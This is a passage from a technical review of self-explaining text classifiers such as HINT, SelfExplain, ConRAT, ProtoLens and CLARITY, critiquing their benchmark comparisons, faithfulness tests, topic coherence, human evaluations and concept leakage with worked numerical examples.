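BERT usually beats recurrent networks like HAN, but here it scored slightly lower. Yan and colleagues suggest that HAN benefits from its hierarchical structure. Results from other papers suggest instead that BERT underperformed in this comparison. In Chen and Ji's tests, the best VMASK network reached 93.0% on IMDB, and the same network without VMASK reached 91.8%. The BERT in the HINT comparison was only about as accurate as BERT Mini, a much smaller version, which got 87.7% in Dai and Goebel's tests.

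A footnote in the HINT paper attributes the lower VMASK result to a different split between training and test reviews. The split can't explain the whole gap of almost five points, because with 25,000 test reviews, the random choice of test reviews typically changes the accuracy by about 0.2 points.

The preparation of the texts is a better candidate. Yan and colleagues kept the 15,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with a marker for unknown words. They also cut off sentences after 60 words and reviews after ten sentences, so any verdict that came later was lost. BERT can often use rare words because it splits them into familiar pieces, so removing them first would harm its predictions more than those of the other models. But the paper doesn't say whether BERT received the prepared texts or the originals, and mentions only BERT's usual limit of 512 tokens.

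The comparison was fair if every model read the same shortened texts, but it only covers shortened texts. On ordinary film reviews, HINT would probably be a few points less accurate than a well-trained BERT. Comparing HINT with BERT run on the original reviews would settle this.

HINT's topics also contribute little to its lead on film reviews. When Yan and colleagues removed the graph that mixes sentences according to their topics, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 89.11% to 89.00%. Without the graph, the topics presumably cannot influence the prediction for a new review. The remaining model is simpler than HAN but still beats it by a percentage point, so HINT's lead may come from ordinary choices such as the word embeddings or the training settings.

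On the *Guardian* articles, removing the graph lowered the score by 0.50 points, more than half of HINT's lead over VMASK. Topics probably help more there because the class of a news article is itself a broad subject.

### Removing the important words

To test the word explanations, Yan and colleagues removed the words each model ranked highest and measured how far its accuracy fell. The table shows each model's drop on IMDB in percentage points, with examples of the removed words.

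| Words removed | VMASK | HINT | Examples for VMASK | Examples for HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.2 | brilliantly, tough | unwatchable, flawless |
| 40 | 2.8 | 3.8 | timeless, failed | comedies, screenwriter |
| 60 | 2.3 | 4.6 | recommend, poorly | scripts, werewolf |

At 20 words, both lists contain mainly opinion words and the models lose about the same, but at 60 words HINT loses twice as much as VMASK. Yan and colleagues suspect that words like "screenwriter" carry a hidden polarity because they belong to topics that reviewers tend to like or dislike.

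That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. VMASK lost 2.8 points when 40 words were removed but only 2.3 when 60 were, so the drops must be uncertain by about half a point. There is also no comparison with removing randomly chosen words. Each list was tested on a different model, so HINT may simply be more sensitive to missing words.

The size of HINT's fall is also puzzling. A fall of 4.6 points means that HINT misclassified a net 1,150 more test reviews, and removing "werewolf" can only affect reviews that contain it. The other words on the list may be much more common. The paper describes them as the top words "in each topic", which could mean 60 words from each of the 50 topics, although the table of results suggests 60 in total.

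A more serious problem is that these words come from the lists that describe the topics, not from the words HINT highlights in a review. Yan and colleagues also tested removing the words with the highest α, which HINT shows as label-relevant, and the words with the highest β, which it shows as topic words. Both did worse than VMASK's words. So the experiment supports using HINT's topic lists to identify which words matter to the model, but it counts against using the highlighted words that a reader sees.

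For this comparison, Yan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the number of removed words and the fall in accuracy. A high correlation means that accuracy falls steadily, whatever the size of the fall. Falls of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points would give a correlation of 1, as would falls of 5, 10 and 15. The three pairs of values in the table give about 0.96 for HINT and 0.69 for VMASK.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Yan and colleagues gave a reason to distrust removal tests on a whole dataset. Their invented example compares the words "exciting" and "touching" in a two-part collection of reviews, and gives the share of reviews a model gets wrong when each word is removed.

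| Reviews | Without "exciting" | Without "touching" |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | 6 of 47 (12.8%) | 12 of 96 (12.5%) |
| Part B | 8 of 112 (7.1%) | 6 of 87 (6.9%) |
| All | 14 of 159 (8.8%) | 18 of 183 (9.8%) |

"Exciting" matters slightly more in each part, but "touching" seems to matter more overall because it occurs more often in part A, where removing a word hurts predictions more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The draft uses it to argue for dividing texts by topic, but HINT's removal test measures accuracy over the whole dataset and could mislead in the same way.

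### The ERASER curves

Yan and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness (which they call completeness) and sufficiency on ERASER's film reviews, after training the models on IMDB. This time they ranked the words in each review by HINT's weights, using both branches, and then removed the top words or kept only those, at ERASER's five levels from 1% to 50%.

HINT had the best comprehensiveness at every level, though its lead shrank as more words were removed. HAN and VMASK were about equal up to 5%, and VMASK did better beyond that. On sufficiency, HINT and HAN both did better than VMASK when only a few words remained, and the difference between HAN and VMASK faded above 20%. The paper plots these results without giving the values, so it's hard to tell how large the differences are.

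This is better evidence for the highlighted words than the removal test, because it uses the weights that HINT computes for each review. But it compares three different models without the normalisation that Edin and colleagues recommend, and it doesn't include a random ranking as a baseline. The reviews average 728 words and HINT's usual limits allow at most 600, so HINT processed only part of a typical review unless Yan and colleagues relaxed those limits.

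### Can HINT find the right sentence?

Yan and colleagues used the beer reviews to test explanations at the sentence level. They trained HINT, HAN and VMASK to predict ratings, then compared each model's most important text with the sentences people had marked for each aspect. The table gives precision and recall in percent.

| Aspect | HardKuma | A2R | VMASK | HAN | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
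| Look | 81.0 / 69.9 | 84.7 / 71.2 | 33.8 / 28.5 | 76.1 / 58.2 | 84.4 / 67.0 |
| Smell | 74.0 / 72.4 | 79.3 / 71.3 | 16.0 / 13.5 | 56.0 / 48.1 | 59.4 / 54.8 |
| Palate | 45.4 / 73.0 | 64.2 / 60.9 | 27.0 / 36.8 | 71.6 / 66.0 | 70.4 / 65.1 |

HINT is close to A2R on look but far behind it on smell. HINT and HAN both beat A2R on palate, which is surprising because only A2R was built to extract rationales. HINT beats HAN by 8.3 points of precision on look and 3.4 on smell, but HAN is slightly better on palate.

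The comparison with VMASK is uneven because HINT and HAN each selected one whole sentence, while VMASK selected the top 15% of words from anywhere in the text. People had also marked whole sentences, so a model that picks the right sentence gets credit for every word in it, including "the" and "a".

Suppose a 145-word review describes the smell in one sentence of 18 words. HINT would score 100% on both precision and recall by picking that sentence. VMASK would select 22 words. If these were the five words in that sentence that describe the smell and 17 from elsewhere in the review, its precision would be 23% and its recall 28%, even though it had found everything important in the sentence. A fairer test would select the sentence with the highest total VMASK score.

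The figures for HardKuma and A2R come from the A2R paper, whose experiments left out HardKuma's strong continuity constraint. HardKuma did better in its original tests.

It is also unclear how HINT ranks sentences. Unlike HAN, it has no sentence weights, and Yan and colleagues refer to "importance scores" without defining them. Two examples in the earlier draft give some idea of the size of these scores. In a four-sentence film review, the topic covering sentences 1 and 3 has a weight of 0.50, and the other two sentences have 0.26 and 0.24. In an eight-sentence review of a dentist, two topics with two sentences each have weights of 0.253 and 0.255.

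If all sentences counted equally, one sentence out of four would have a share of 0.25, as would two out of eight. So the sentences counted almost equally in both reviews, as expected from the limits on HINT's edge weights. Yan and colleagues explain the negative verdict on the film by pointing to the topic with the highest weight, but that topic ranks highest because it contains two sentences.

HINT also gave the wrong polarity to the last sentence of the dentist review, which thanks the dentist and calls him awesome, though it classified the whole review correctly. The published paper leaves this example out. Neither version measures how often the polarities are right or tests whether deleting a whole sentence shifts the prediction as its polarity suggests.

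The dentist review is a good reason for people to keep checking models like HINT, although King's College London's *Research, Collaboration, Impact! Making text classification more explainable* (2023), an article about HINT and two related projects, claims that models with built-in interpretability no longer need checking afterwards. In the same article, Yulan He, one of HINT's creators, says only that HINT produces explanations without human labels.

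### Are the topics coherent?

A topic is easier to interpret if its most probable words belong together. Coherence measures estimate this from how the words occur in real texts. A common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares how often two words x and y occur together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ) / (−log p(x, y))

If "plot" occurs in 10% of texts, "script" in 5% and both in 1%, they occur together twice as often as chance would predict, and their NPMI is 0.15. NPMI is zero for unrelated words and negative for words that occur together less often than chance would predict. UCI is a similar measure but is not normalized. CV compares the contexts in which the words occur. Higher scores are better for all three.

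| Measure | Dataset | LDA | Scholar | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | IMDB | 0.341 | 0.351 | 0.401 |
| CV | Yelp | 0.377 | 0.424 | 0.445 |
| CV | Guardian | 0.362 | 0.373 | 0.423 |
| NPMI | IMDB | −0.032 | −0.057 | −0.068 |
| NPMI | Yelp | −0.039 | −0.061 | −0.039 |
| NPMI | Guardian | −0.140 | −0.286 | −0.108 |
| UCI | IMDB | −1.936 | −2.010 | −1.992 |
| UCI | Yelp | −1.495 | −2.188 | −1.385 |
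| UCI | Guardian | −2.858 | −1.207 | −3.085 |

HINT has the best CV score on every dataset. Its NPMI score is the worst for IMDB, tied with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) for Yelp and the best for the *Guardian*, but its UCI score for the *Guardian* is the worst. Yan and colleagues think HINT does well on CV because it scores words by their embeddings. Words with similar embeddings tend to occur in similar contexts, which raises CV scores even if the words rarely occur together.

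Every NPMI and UCI score in the table is negative, for LDA and Scholar as well as HINT. By these measures, the top words of an average topic occur together less often than chance would predict. Rare words could explain this, since two rare words may never appear in the same text even if they relate to the same subject.

Some of HINT's word lists look sensible, such as one for sports news that includes "heptathlon", "800m" and "full-back". Others make sense only if read generously. In the earlier draft, the five words for a film topic named "Environment" are "species", "inches", "bow", "nations" and "earth". HINT rates this topic as strongly negative, with a score of 0.919, and Yan and colleagues conclude that reviewers dislike damage to the environment, although none of the five words refers to damage. In the dentist review, HINT put the closing thanks in the same topic as a sentence about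 digging out a broken filling.

### What happens without the topic machinery?

If topics make HINT's explanations more faithful, removing parts of the topic branch or the graph should lower comprehensiveness. Yan and colleagues tried this on 200 test documents, presumably per dataset.

| Version | IMDB | Yelp | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HINT | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| TF-IDF in place of the learned β weights | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
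| Uniform starting weights in place of TF-IDF | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| No penalty on overlap between branches | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No penalty on topic vectors | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No graph | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Removing the graph has the clearest effect on the *Guardian* articles, where comprehensiveness halves. It makes no difference on Yelp. But sufficiency improves slightly without the graph, from 0.05 to 0.04 on the articles and from 0.11 to 0.10 on IMDB.

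The model without the graph may just spread its evidence over more words, so the fall to 0.08 doesn't prove that the highlighted words became a worse guide to the decisions.

On Yelp, removing the penalty on overlap between the two branches halves comprehensiveness, from 0.22 to 0.11, even though that penalty has a weight of only 0.00005 in the total loss. Either this tiny term has a large effect on training, or scores from 200 documents are noisy. The paper gives no margins of error. Yan and colleagues also say it doesn't matter whether the topic branch starts from TF-IDF or uniform weights. The comprehensiveness scores for IMDB and the *Guardian* fit that claim, but on Yelp the score fell from 0.22 to 0.12.

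### Three raters and a hundred explanations

Three people with at least a master's degree in computer science rated the explanations that HINT, HAN and VMASK generated for 100 documents, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | HAN | VMASK | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
| Faithfulness | 3.92 | 4.06 | 4.28 |
| Informativeness | 3.79 | 3.93 | 4.11 |

HINT has the highest average on all three criteria, by about a fifth of a point. Yan and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, and the raters often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.37 means they agreed about 62% of the time.

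According to their instructions, the raters judged correctness by guessing the document's label from the explanation and comparing their guess with the true label. They judged faithfulness by checking whether the explanation led to the label the model had predicted. The two checks are the same whenever the model is right. If the documents were IMDB reviews, HINT would be right on about 89 of them, so its correctness and faithfulness scores could differ only because of the other 11 or so.

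HINT also has a built-in advantage on both questions because it colours each sentence green for positive or red for negative, while HAN and VMASK show only which words or sentences are important. A rater who sees three red sentences and one green one can guess "negative" without reading them.

Informativeness measured whether raters could identify the main topic, its polarity and any secondary topic. HINT led VMASK by 0.18, which is less than one might expect given that only HINT shows topics, as word clouds. The raters could probably work out the main topic from the review itself, which the published examples print in full with the important words highlighted.

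The faithfulness question measures how well people can predict HINT's label from its explanation. That is useful, but it doesn't show what HINT used to reach the label. These raters would probably give very high scores to Hsia and colleagues' trick of letting a classifier decide first and then highlighting the words most typical of its answer.

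## How do models built on concepts and prototypes explain their decisions?

HINT explains its decisions with unnamed topics that it learns. Other self-explaining classifiers use phrases, passages, typical example sentences or named concepts such as "criticises the plot". These are usually easier to understand than a list of highlighted words, but they are reasons for a prediction only if the prediction depends on them, which some of these models don't require.

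### Phrases from the text and from the training data

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) adds two explanation layers to pretrained classifiers such as RoBERTa. One layer scores the phrases in the input and the other retrieves phrases from the training set. A parser finds the phrases by analysing the grammar of each sentence. In "But the plot is simply dreadful", the phrases would include "the plot", "simply dreadful" and "is simply dreadful".

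The layer for input phrases gives each one a relevance score:

relevance = p(whole text) − p(text without the phrase)

Both probabilities are for the predicted class. If they were 0.95 with "simply dreadful" and 0.40 without it, the phrase's relevance would be 0.55. This measure resembles comprehensiveness, except that SelfExplain never deletes the phrase. It subtracts the vector of the whole text from the vector of the phrase and feeds the difference to a small extra classifier, whose output it uses as the prediction without the phrase. Training then pushes a weighted sum of these outputs toward the correct label. This conflicts with their purpose, because removing "simply dreadful" should move the output away from "negative".

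The other layer compares the vector of the whole text with a store of all the phrases in the training data and returns the five or ten most similar. The layer measures only similarity, although Rajagopal and colleagues call these phrases influential. It doesn't test whether a phrase influenced the prediction, that is, whether the model would have predicted something else without it.

A third layer predicts the label from the vector of the whole text alone, without using either kind of phrase. Rajagopal and colleagues found that all three layers nearly always predict the same label, but the layers could still be using different evidence.

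They also trained a new classifier on the explanations alone, using the FRESH method. With phrases from the input, it classified 84% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 81% for words chosen by attention. With phrases from the training set, it reached 93%, higher than the 90% it reached with the full text. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the retrieved phrases help to disambiguate the sentence. Another possible explanation is that SelfExplain retrieves phrases that fit a prediction it has already made. For a sentence complaining about a film's narrative, it retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed", which show that the prediction is negative but have nothing to do with narrative. Hsia and colleagues' trick of predicting first and then choosing typical words worked similarly.

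The phrases from the input have better support. When Rajagopal and colleagues removed the top phrase from 50 sentences, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 14%, or roughly seven sentences. They didn't compare this with removing a random phrase.

### Concepts as passages of text

ConRAT, introduced in *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021), bases its prediction on the passages it displays. It builds on the selector and predictor of Lei and colleagues, but its selector chooses several passages instead of one rationale. Each passage belongs to a numbered concept, and training needs only the document's label.

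For each concept, the selector picks a starting word and keeps a fixed number of words from there. If that number is six, it could pick "But the plot is simply dreadful" from the film review for one concept and "Both leads are warm and funny" for another. For a third, it would have to pick "The photography is beautiful. Both leads", because the review's first sentence has only four words. Another component then determines whether each concept is present in the document.

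The predictor encodes each passage separately and adds up the results:

class probabilities = softmax( Σₖ αₖ sₖ Pₖ )

Here Pₖ contains the class scores from passage k, αₖ is a learned weight for the concept, and sₖ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Suppose the passages about the plot, acting and camerawork add 2.8, −1.5 and −0.7 to the score for "negative" relative to "positive". The total is 0.6, so the probability of "negative" is 0.65. Without the passage about acting, it would be 0.89. HINT's sentence polarities can't be added up like this.

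Two penalties keep the concepts distinct. One discourages passages that share words, and the other discourages passages with similar vectors. An earlier model, *EDUCE* (2019) by Bouchacourt and Denoyer, used a small classifier for the same purpose, which predicted the concept each passage belonged to. Antognini and Faltings report that EDUCE predicted labels poorly.

In a test on beer reviews, ConRAT learned ten concepts from the overall rating alone. The researchers kept the five that overlapped least and matched them by hand to appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. With 20-word passages, ConRAT's average token F1 was 44.9, ranging from 32.3 for palate to 60.7 for overall impression. The best rival averaged 34.8, although it had a separate model for each aspect, trained on that aspect's ratings. With ten-word passages, ConRAT averaged 28.0 and the best rival 25.5.

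ConRAT can partly separate the aspects of a beer without aspect labels. But matching its concepts to aspects by hand helps its score, because nothing in the model links concept 7 to aroma. Pruning the concepts from ten to five also overrides the component that detects missing concepts. In the published formula, all five remaining concepts count as present in every review, so ConRAT would display a passage for aroma even if the reviewer never mentioned it.

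Making the concepts look more human slightly lowered accuracy. In a version with five concepts and ten-word passages, removing the penalty on shared words raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% but lowered token F1 from 26.9 to 18.4. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy to spurious correlations and acknowledge that nothing in ConRAT rules these out. Its selector also reads the whole review, so it could still covertly encode information in its choice of passages.

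### Comparing passages with prototypes

A prototype model classifies a text by its similarity to typical examples. ProtoLens does this with passages instead of whole documents. Its developers described it in 2024 (Wei and Zhu, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*), and a later version appeared at a major language-processing conference (Wei and Zhu, 2025, *ProtoLens*). In the 2024 version, the model works like this:

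1. It cuts the text into overlapping runs of words, usually five words long, and compares the vector of each run with every prototype.
2. For each prototype, a small network uses these similarities to choose a central position μ and a width σ.
3. A mask keeps the words near that position, and the model encodes the masked text again.
4. The model measures the similarity between the result and the prototype. Logistic regression multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the label.

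The mask value of the word at position x is:

m(x) = (R + σ − |μ − x|) / R, cut off at 0 and 1

R sets how gradually the mask fades out. With σ = 2 and R = 4, words up to two positions from the centre have a value of 1, a word three positions away has 0.75, and a word six positions away has 0. Wei and Zhu describe the mask as a list of zeros and ones, but their formula also gives values in between, so the classifier can use partly masked words just outside the displayed passage.

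A prototype is a list of numbers, so Wei and Zhu link it to real sentences. During training, they repeatedly move each prototype towards the average of the three most similar sentences from a set of representative ones. Those three sentences describe the prototype. In one positive film review, ProtoLens matched "some great actors playing these characters" to a prototype whose sentences praise the acting. The table shows the three prototypes in that explanation.

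| Passage | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| highly entertaining flick | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| crime comedy that's often very funny | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |
| some great actors playing these characters | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |

The contributions are part of the model's calculation, which is an advantage over attention weights. But the explanation shows only the three prototypes with the highest similarity. If the model has ten, as in Wei and Zhu's example, the other seven also affect the result. An omitted prototype with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of −0.9 would subtract 0.45, and four like it would outweigh the three in the table.

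The examples also let a reader spot doubtful matches. In a negative review of a disaster film, ProtoLens selected "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matched it to sentences from viewers who had to force themselves to keep watching. The selected words alone don't express that reluctance, but the reader can see the comparison and disagree with it.

ProtoLens had the highest accuracy on all five review datasets, with 90.3% on IMDB. The pretrained model in the comparison, MPNet, reached only 84.6% on IMDB, below the 87.7% of a simple model based on word counts. A well-trained MPNet would probably do better, so this comparison doesn't establish that ProtoLens beats ordinary classifiers. Wei and Zhu judge the explanations mainly through examples and don't measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency in their main results.

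The published training loss also contains a mistake. One term is meant to keep prototypes different from one another, but it adds up the distances between them, so minimising the loss as written would pull them together. The code may well use the opposite sign, since removing the term lowered accuracy on every dataset.

*ProtoSiTex* (2025) extends prototypes to texts with several labels. An extra loss makes its results consistent across parts of sentences, whole sentences and documents, so its explanations have levels similar to HINT's.

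### CLARITY's path from words to concepts to labels

CLARITY combines a rationale with a layer of concepts. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, describe three stages:

text → mask → concept vector → label

A pretrained encoder, usually DistilBERT, first turns each word into a vector. The selector then outputs a mask that should keep one unbroken passage of about 20% of the text. The model averages the vectors of the kept words, and a small network turns the average into a concept vector, whose numbers, between 0 and 1, measure how active each concept is. A classifier predicts the label from the concepts. The number of concepts is fixed in advance, at 50 for film-review sentences and 200 for sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

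The selector chooses the passage using gradients of the loss, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each word. Computing the loss requires the correct label, which is available during training but not for a new text. Bailleux and colleagues don't explain what replaces the label in that case.

The training loss has four terms, each with its own weight:

- **Classification** is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability.
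- **Contiguity** is the penalty on switches between kept and dropped words that Lei and colleagues also used.
- **Diversity** penalises concepts whose weight vectors are not at right angles.
- **Sparsity** penalises rationales that miss the target length and concept vectors with many active concepts.

After training, a researcher can intervene on a concept by changing its value and rerunning only the classifier. Setting the value to 0 tests whether the concept is necessary for the prediction, and setting it to 1 tests whether it is sufficient. For example, if the probability of "negative" fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when a concept was set to 0, that concept would clearly matter. This is like setting HINT's topic values by hand, except that CLARITY's concepts are supposed to contain all the information the classifier uses.

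### Testing CLARITY's claims

Bailleux and colleagues report that CLARITY's accuracy is close to that of ordinary classifiers. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, CLARITY with DistilBERT reached 90.6%, compared with 91.0% for the larger BERT-base, which gives no explanations. The table shows CLARITY's results with five encoders. Agreement is the share of texts that get the same label from the rationale alone as from the full text.

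| Encoder | Accuracy on AG News | Agreement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 90.6% | 88% | 0.82 |
| BERT-base | 90.8% | 92% | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.1% | 91% | 0.71 |
| BERT-large | 91.9% | 89% | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.3% | 87% | 0.58 |

Some of the comparison figures can't be right as labelled. The accuracy table lists LIME with BERT-base at 89.2% on AG News, but LIME only explains a classifier's predictions and can't change them, so the figure should be 91.0%, the same as for BERT-base alone.

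In a separate comparison, selecting words by gradients gave 92% agreement and standard attention gave 81%. Bailleux and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but it is closer to sufficiency, and it ignores changes in confidence. If the probability of a label fell from 0.99 to 0.55, the prediction would still count as agreement. They didn't measure comprehensiveness or compare the results with random passages.

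Long rationales may also account for some of the agreement. On film-review sentences, CLARITY's rationales settled at about 16 tokens. Rajagopal and colleagues report that sentences in the same dataset average 19 words, so these rationales seem to cover most of a sentence, not the intended fifth. Even so, agreement on this dataset was only 85%.

The stability score measures how often a text's rationale changed by more than 30% of its words from one pass through the training data to the next. Over 20 passes, a score of 0.82 means about four such changes and 0.58 means about eight. So the larger models predicted more accurately but kept changing which words they selected. The score doesn't show whether two separately trained models would select the same words.

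One of Bailleux and colleagues' requirements for a rationale is faithfulness, which they define as giving nearly the same prediction as the full text. However, none of the four loss terms compares those two predictions. DistilBERT also encodes the whole text before the selector drops any words, so the vectors of the kept words can still contain information from the dropped words. The missing comparison would matter less if the classifier had access only to the rationale, because the classification loss would then reward rationales that support the correct label.

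CLARITY has an optional skip connection, which gives the classifier the encoder's vector for the whole text alongside the concepts. The classifier could then work like an ordinary DistilBERT classifier, without using any of the concepts. The claim that CLARITY predicts from the concepts alone therefore holds only when the connection is off, and Bailleux and colleagues don't specify whether it was off for the published results. They can hold the connection's contribution fixed during an intervention to isolate the effect of a concept, but the model can still use the connection the rest of the time.

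**Concepts without distinct meanings.** CLARITY's concepts have numbers instead of names. On restaurant reviews, Concept_12 had an activation of 0.87 or 0.88 whether the review was about food, service, ambience or noise. Bailleux and colleagues suspect that it captures general sentiment. In another analysis, the ten most active concepts were all active in the same 20 examples and no others, so together they provide no more information than one of them would.

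The diversity term can't prevent this, because weight vectors at right angles can still respond to the same input. For example, the input (2, 2) scores 2 against both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Bailleux and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity constraint may not be working and that individual concepts may be hard to interpret.

The interventions give little sign that single concepts matter. In four of five examples, changing any one of the top concepts left the probability of "positive" close to 1. In the fifth, the probability was near 0 whichever concept was changed. The paper calls this a complete reversal, but the same result would appear if the model had already classified that review as negative and the interventions had no effect. Either the concepts are redundant or the information behind the prediction reaches the classifier by another route. Changing all ten concepts at once, with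 the skip connection off, would help show which.

CLARITY is also poorly suited to long documents with mixed opinions. It takes at most 128 tokens of input and is designed to select a single passage of no more than 25. In a longer version of the film review, the praise for the actors and the complaint about the plot could be too far apart to fit into one rationale. Bailleux and colleagues found that, of the rationales that failed to preserve the prediction, 42% involved information that was only implied and 31% lacked context, such as a word that modifies another.

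### Concepts that a language model names

In a concept bottleneck, the prediction must pass through concepts with names that people can understand. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the usual structure, in which one model labels the concepts and another predicts the class from those labels. For the film review, the concept labels might be:

| Concept | Score |
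|---|---|
| criticises the plot | 1 |
| praises the acting | 1 |
| praises the camerawork | 1 |
| recommends the film | 0 |

If the final classifier had weights for "negative" of 3, −1, −1 and −2, the score would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, or a probability of 0.73. If the label for "praises the acting" is wrong, a person can intervene by changing it to 0, which raises the probability to 0.88.

The original method needed people to choose the concepts and label examples of them. According to Bailleux and colleagues, Text Bottleneck Models (2023) use a large language model to find the concepts instead. CB-LLM (2025) trains neurons in a language model to match scores for named concepts, and its classifier uses those neurons. Another 2025 model, the complete textual concept bottleneck, uses small language models to generate concept labels, so it needs no predefined list. It is also designed to include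 enough concepts for the task and to prevent leakage.

Bailleux and colleagues measured 90.0% accuracy on AG News for CB-LLM with BERT, slightly below CLARITY with the same encoder. They also point out that concept bottlenecks usually work on whole texts. The label "criticises the plot" is clearer than Concept_12, but it doesn't show where the criticism is. One remedy is to have a language model mark the relevant passages afterwards. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a model with 20 learned concepts, for which GPT-4o-mini highlighted passages in 100 examples per concept. The highlights show which words GPT-4o-mini matched to a concept, and these may differ from the words that activated the concept in the classifier.

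### Leakage around a concept layer

A concept's score can carry information unrelated to its name. This leakage is easiest to see when scores can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the concept "discusses the acting" scores 0.95 in every positive review and 0.85 in every negative one. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly with a threshold of 0.90, even though the concept is equally true of both. The explanation would list acting as the reason, but the classifier would be relying on the 0.10 difference between the scores. Rounding both scores to 1 would remove this signal.

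The way the two parts learn also affects leakage. The final classifier can learn from true concept labels, from the predictions of a finished concept model, or together with the concept model. The last two methods give it a chance to learn what small differences in the predicted scores mean, while the first doesn't because true labels are only 0 or 1.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a way to measure leakage when the true concept labels are known. It orders the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the class. Two simple classifiers then predict the class from the first ℓ concepts, one using the true concept labels and the other using the model's concept scores. The measure is the difference in their F1 scores:

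gap = F1(predicted concepts) − F1(true concepts)

For the film reviews, the first three concepts might be "mentions the running time", "names the director" and "discusses the acting". If a classifier had an F1 of 0.52 using their true labels and 0.81 using their predicted scores, the gap of 0.29 would mean that the scores contain information about the reviewer's opinion that the labels don't. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this leakage, because leakage often improves the prediction.

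However, a positive gap isn't always a fault. "Criticises the plot" is a yes-or-no label, but a reviewer may criticise a plot mildly or fiercely. A score that reflects the strength of the criticism contains more information than the label and still fits the concept's name.

The measure also needs true concept labels, which a language model's concept list doesn't include. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) recommends testing concept-based models on datasets with annotated concepts. Text researchers could use CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with labels for food, service, ambience and noise. A low gap there would be encouraging but wouldn't guarantee a low gap for concepts that a language model invents for another task.

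Leakage is harder to avoid when the concepts don't cover everything the task requires. None of the four concepts in the film-review table captures "I left before the end", so training for accuracy can lead the model to encode that information in one of the four scores. Some designs give such information a separate channel. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* warns that a model that relies too heavily on this channel is no different from one without concepts. CLARITY's skip connection carries the same risk.

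Defenders of leakage argue that a model can use extra information and still respond properly to corrections. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports a test on bird photographs in which researchers replaced predicted concepts with correct ones. With a complete set of 112 concepts, every model that allowed leakage became more accurate after corrections, though one improved only minimally. Some of these models had not improved when the set was incomplete. The same test would suit text. A developer could correct a model's predicted concepts on CEBaB and check whether its predicted ratings improve.

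### How the designs compare with HINT

The table compares the models by who names their units of explanation, whether the prediction must pass through these units, and whether the explanation links those units to places in the text.

| Model | Who names the units? | Must the prediction pass through them? | Linked to places in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | A person or a key-phrase program | Topics affect only the mixture of sentences | Yes, to sentences |
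| SelfExplain | Nobody needs to, since it quotes phrases | No | Input phrases only |
| ConRAT | A person, after training | Yes | Yes, one passage per concept |
| ProtoLens | Three training sentences describe each prototype | Yes | Yes, one passage per prototype |
| CLARITY | Nobody | Only without the skip connection | One passage for all concepts together |
| Language-model concept bottlenecks | A language model | Yes, but other information can leak through | Usually not |

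ConRAT and ProtoLens display explanations that most closely match their calculations. Each passage they show contributes separately to the class score, whereas HINT's topics can shift a sentence's influence only slightly. However, HINT covers more of a long review, because it assigns a topic and a polarity to every sentence it reads. ConRAT with five ten-word passages would cover at most 50 words of an average 184-word beer review and leave the rest unexplained.

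Named concepts are the easiest to read, but when the names are chosen before training, leakage can make them differ from what the model learns. HINT's names come after training and can also be wrong, because they summarise a list of words or a single sentence. Swapping words in the text, as in the test for topic names, is a better check on both kinds of name than reading them.

Bailleux and colleagues argue that CLARITY goes further than HINT by learning explicit links between words and concepts, but none of their experiments includes HINT. Their reference list names the wrong authors for both HINT and HEDGE. It also gives HINT's title as "Hierarchical interpretable neural topic guided transformer for nlp", although HINT's encoder is a BiLSTM, not a transformer. Their summaries of other models, including the textual concept bottlenecks, therefore need checking against the original papers.

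## Can an explanation be both faithful and convincing to people?

Faithfulness and plausibility are different properties, as shown by the beer review in which a full stop determined the model's decision. They can conflict when a model relies on evidence that people would reject. But improving one doesn't have to make the other worse, because developers can change the model as well as its explanation.

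### When the right explanation looks wrong

Suppose a classifier was trained on reviews in which most sequels got bad ratings, so it relies on the word "sequel". For "The sequel is dreadful", it assigns "negative" a probability of 0.90. Removing "sequel" lowers the probability to 0.45, while removing "dreadful" lowers it only to 0.88. A person asked to mark the evidence marks only "dreadful".

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 |
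|---|---|---|
| sequel | 0.45 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0.02 | 1 |

Neither word does well on both measures. Highlighting both would give a token F1 of 0.67, but it would present "dreadful" as a reason for the classifier's decision when the word had almost no effect on it.

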